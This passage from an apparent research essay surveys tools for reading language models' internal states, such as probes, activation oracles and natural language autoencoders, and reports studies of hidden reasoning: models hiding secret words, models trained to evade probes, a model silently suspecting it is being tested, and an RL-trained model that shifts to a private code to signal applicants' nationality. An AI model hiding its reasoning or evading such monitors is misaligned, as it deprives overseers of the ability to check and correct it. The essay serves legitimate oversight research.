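The logit lens worked because the model still represented its thoughts in something close to English before converting them into cipher. Internal states can also contain information when the text has none. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* describes probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal numbers. When the task was to count variables in computer code, the probes could predict the correct answer from the model's states while it read a list of animals. They predicted it better than they did without the list, or with a list of numbers, which helped the model less. The animals were the same for every question, so no test of the text could have found anything. The information was in the model's states, although the model might not have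 used it.

### Putting internal states into words

The logit lens gives one token at a time, and a probe detects only what it was trained to detect. Several newer tools produce sentences. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes a language model trained to take another model's internal states as input and answer questions about them in plain English. In one test, the other model had been trained to hint at a secret word without saying it, as in the game Taboo, and the oracle could identify the word.

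*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes a tool that doesn't need a list of questions with known answers. One copy of a model describes an internal state in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the numbers that make up that state from the description alone. Training rewards the first copy when the second succeeds. On a scale where 0 means always guessing the average state and 1 means perfect reconstruction, the trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

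The researchers checked one description by altering it. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. Before the model began the second line, the tool's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into numbers and added the difference to the model's internal state. In about half the attempts, the model dropped the rabbit and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead. The description therefore captured something that affected what the model wrote, though perhaps not the whole plan.

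The tool's descriptions also contain false claims. If a text is about a dynasty, for example, the description may name a king whom the text never mentions. The general themes in a description are more reliable than the details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.

Its most relevant use so far has been to find thoughts that a model doesn't write down. In checks before the release of Opus 4.6, the descriptions sometimes indicated that the model suspected it was being tested when its text didn't mention a test. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the work, reports that this happened on 26 per cent of the problems in a coding benchmark and in less than 1 per cent of real conversations. There is no known answer to check such a suspicion against, but it appeared less often when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote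 the tests to be more realistic, as one would expect if the tool was detecting something real.

Finding nothing with these tools is weak evidence that nothing is there. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in an internal state from whether an oracle can put it into words. It also describes blind spots for particular concepts in oracles that have had further training. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that, with six of the secret-word models, a tool trained to read layer 24 recovered the word more reliably from an earlier layer. A version that read 28 layers at once was better at finding these words.

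*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that in many settings an investigator can learn as much by reading the model's reasoning text as by using an activation oracle. It predicts that oracles will be most useful when a model does much of its computation without writing it down, which describes GPT-6 Astra better than earlier models.

### Codes that nobody planted

Fang and Marks chose the cipher themselves, and they acknowledge that this may have made it easier to read. They took a model that already reasoned in English and adjusted it slightly by training it on translations of its own reasoning. The easiest way for the model to learn the cipher may have been to keep thinking in English and convert the words at the end. A model that slowly developed a code during reinforcement learning might have no English version that researchers could find with the logit lens.

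ROT-13 is also common on the internet. Guo et al. (2026) found in *All Code, No Thought* that models can reason accurately in well-known ciphers such as ROT-13 but struggle with obscure ones, and improve only slowly with extra training. This makes the experiment less representative, but it is also reassuring about current models, because they reason best in ciphers that people already know. However, a code that a model invented would not have to be a cipher for English. It could consist of a few arbitrary symbols, like the letters that stood for heads and tails.

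Researchers can also plant a code that is harder to find. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) used probes to look for a four-letter secret inside models trained to hide it in fluent text. In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) then trained models to evade such probes, and the intended reader could still recover the exact secret in 58 to 79 per cent of cases. A probe that works on today's models could therefore fail on a model that has been under pressure to evade it, so developers have reason not to penalise models during training for what these tools detect.

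Some evidence comes from a code that a model developed by itself. Anwar and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, also about loan applications, in which Farquhar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a model for good decisions without giving it a code. The model first signalled nationality through the tone of its summaries, which anyone could follow. After much more training, it switched to a private code and could learn more from the summaries than the original model could. Comparing these two readers would have detected the code if the developer had thought to ask about loan decisions.

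A model like that would also be a better test for the logit lens than one trained on ROT-13. Researchers could record its internal states before and after the change to a private code, and see whether the applicant's nationality was still readable in the middle layers after it had disappeared from the tone. The case for reading internal states rests on planted ciphers, planted secret words and unspoken suspicions that nobody can confirm. Schulz and colleagues knew of no hidden reasoning in ordinary use, so researchers have no natural example for measuring how often any of these methods would succeed.
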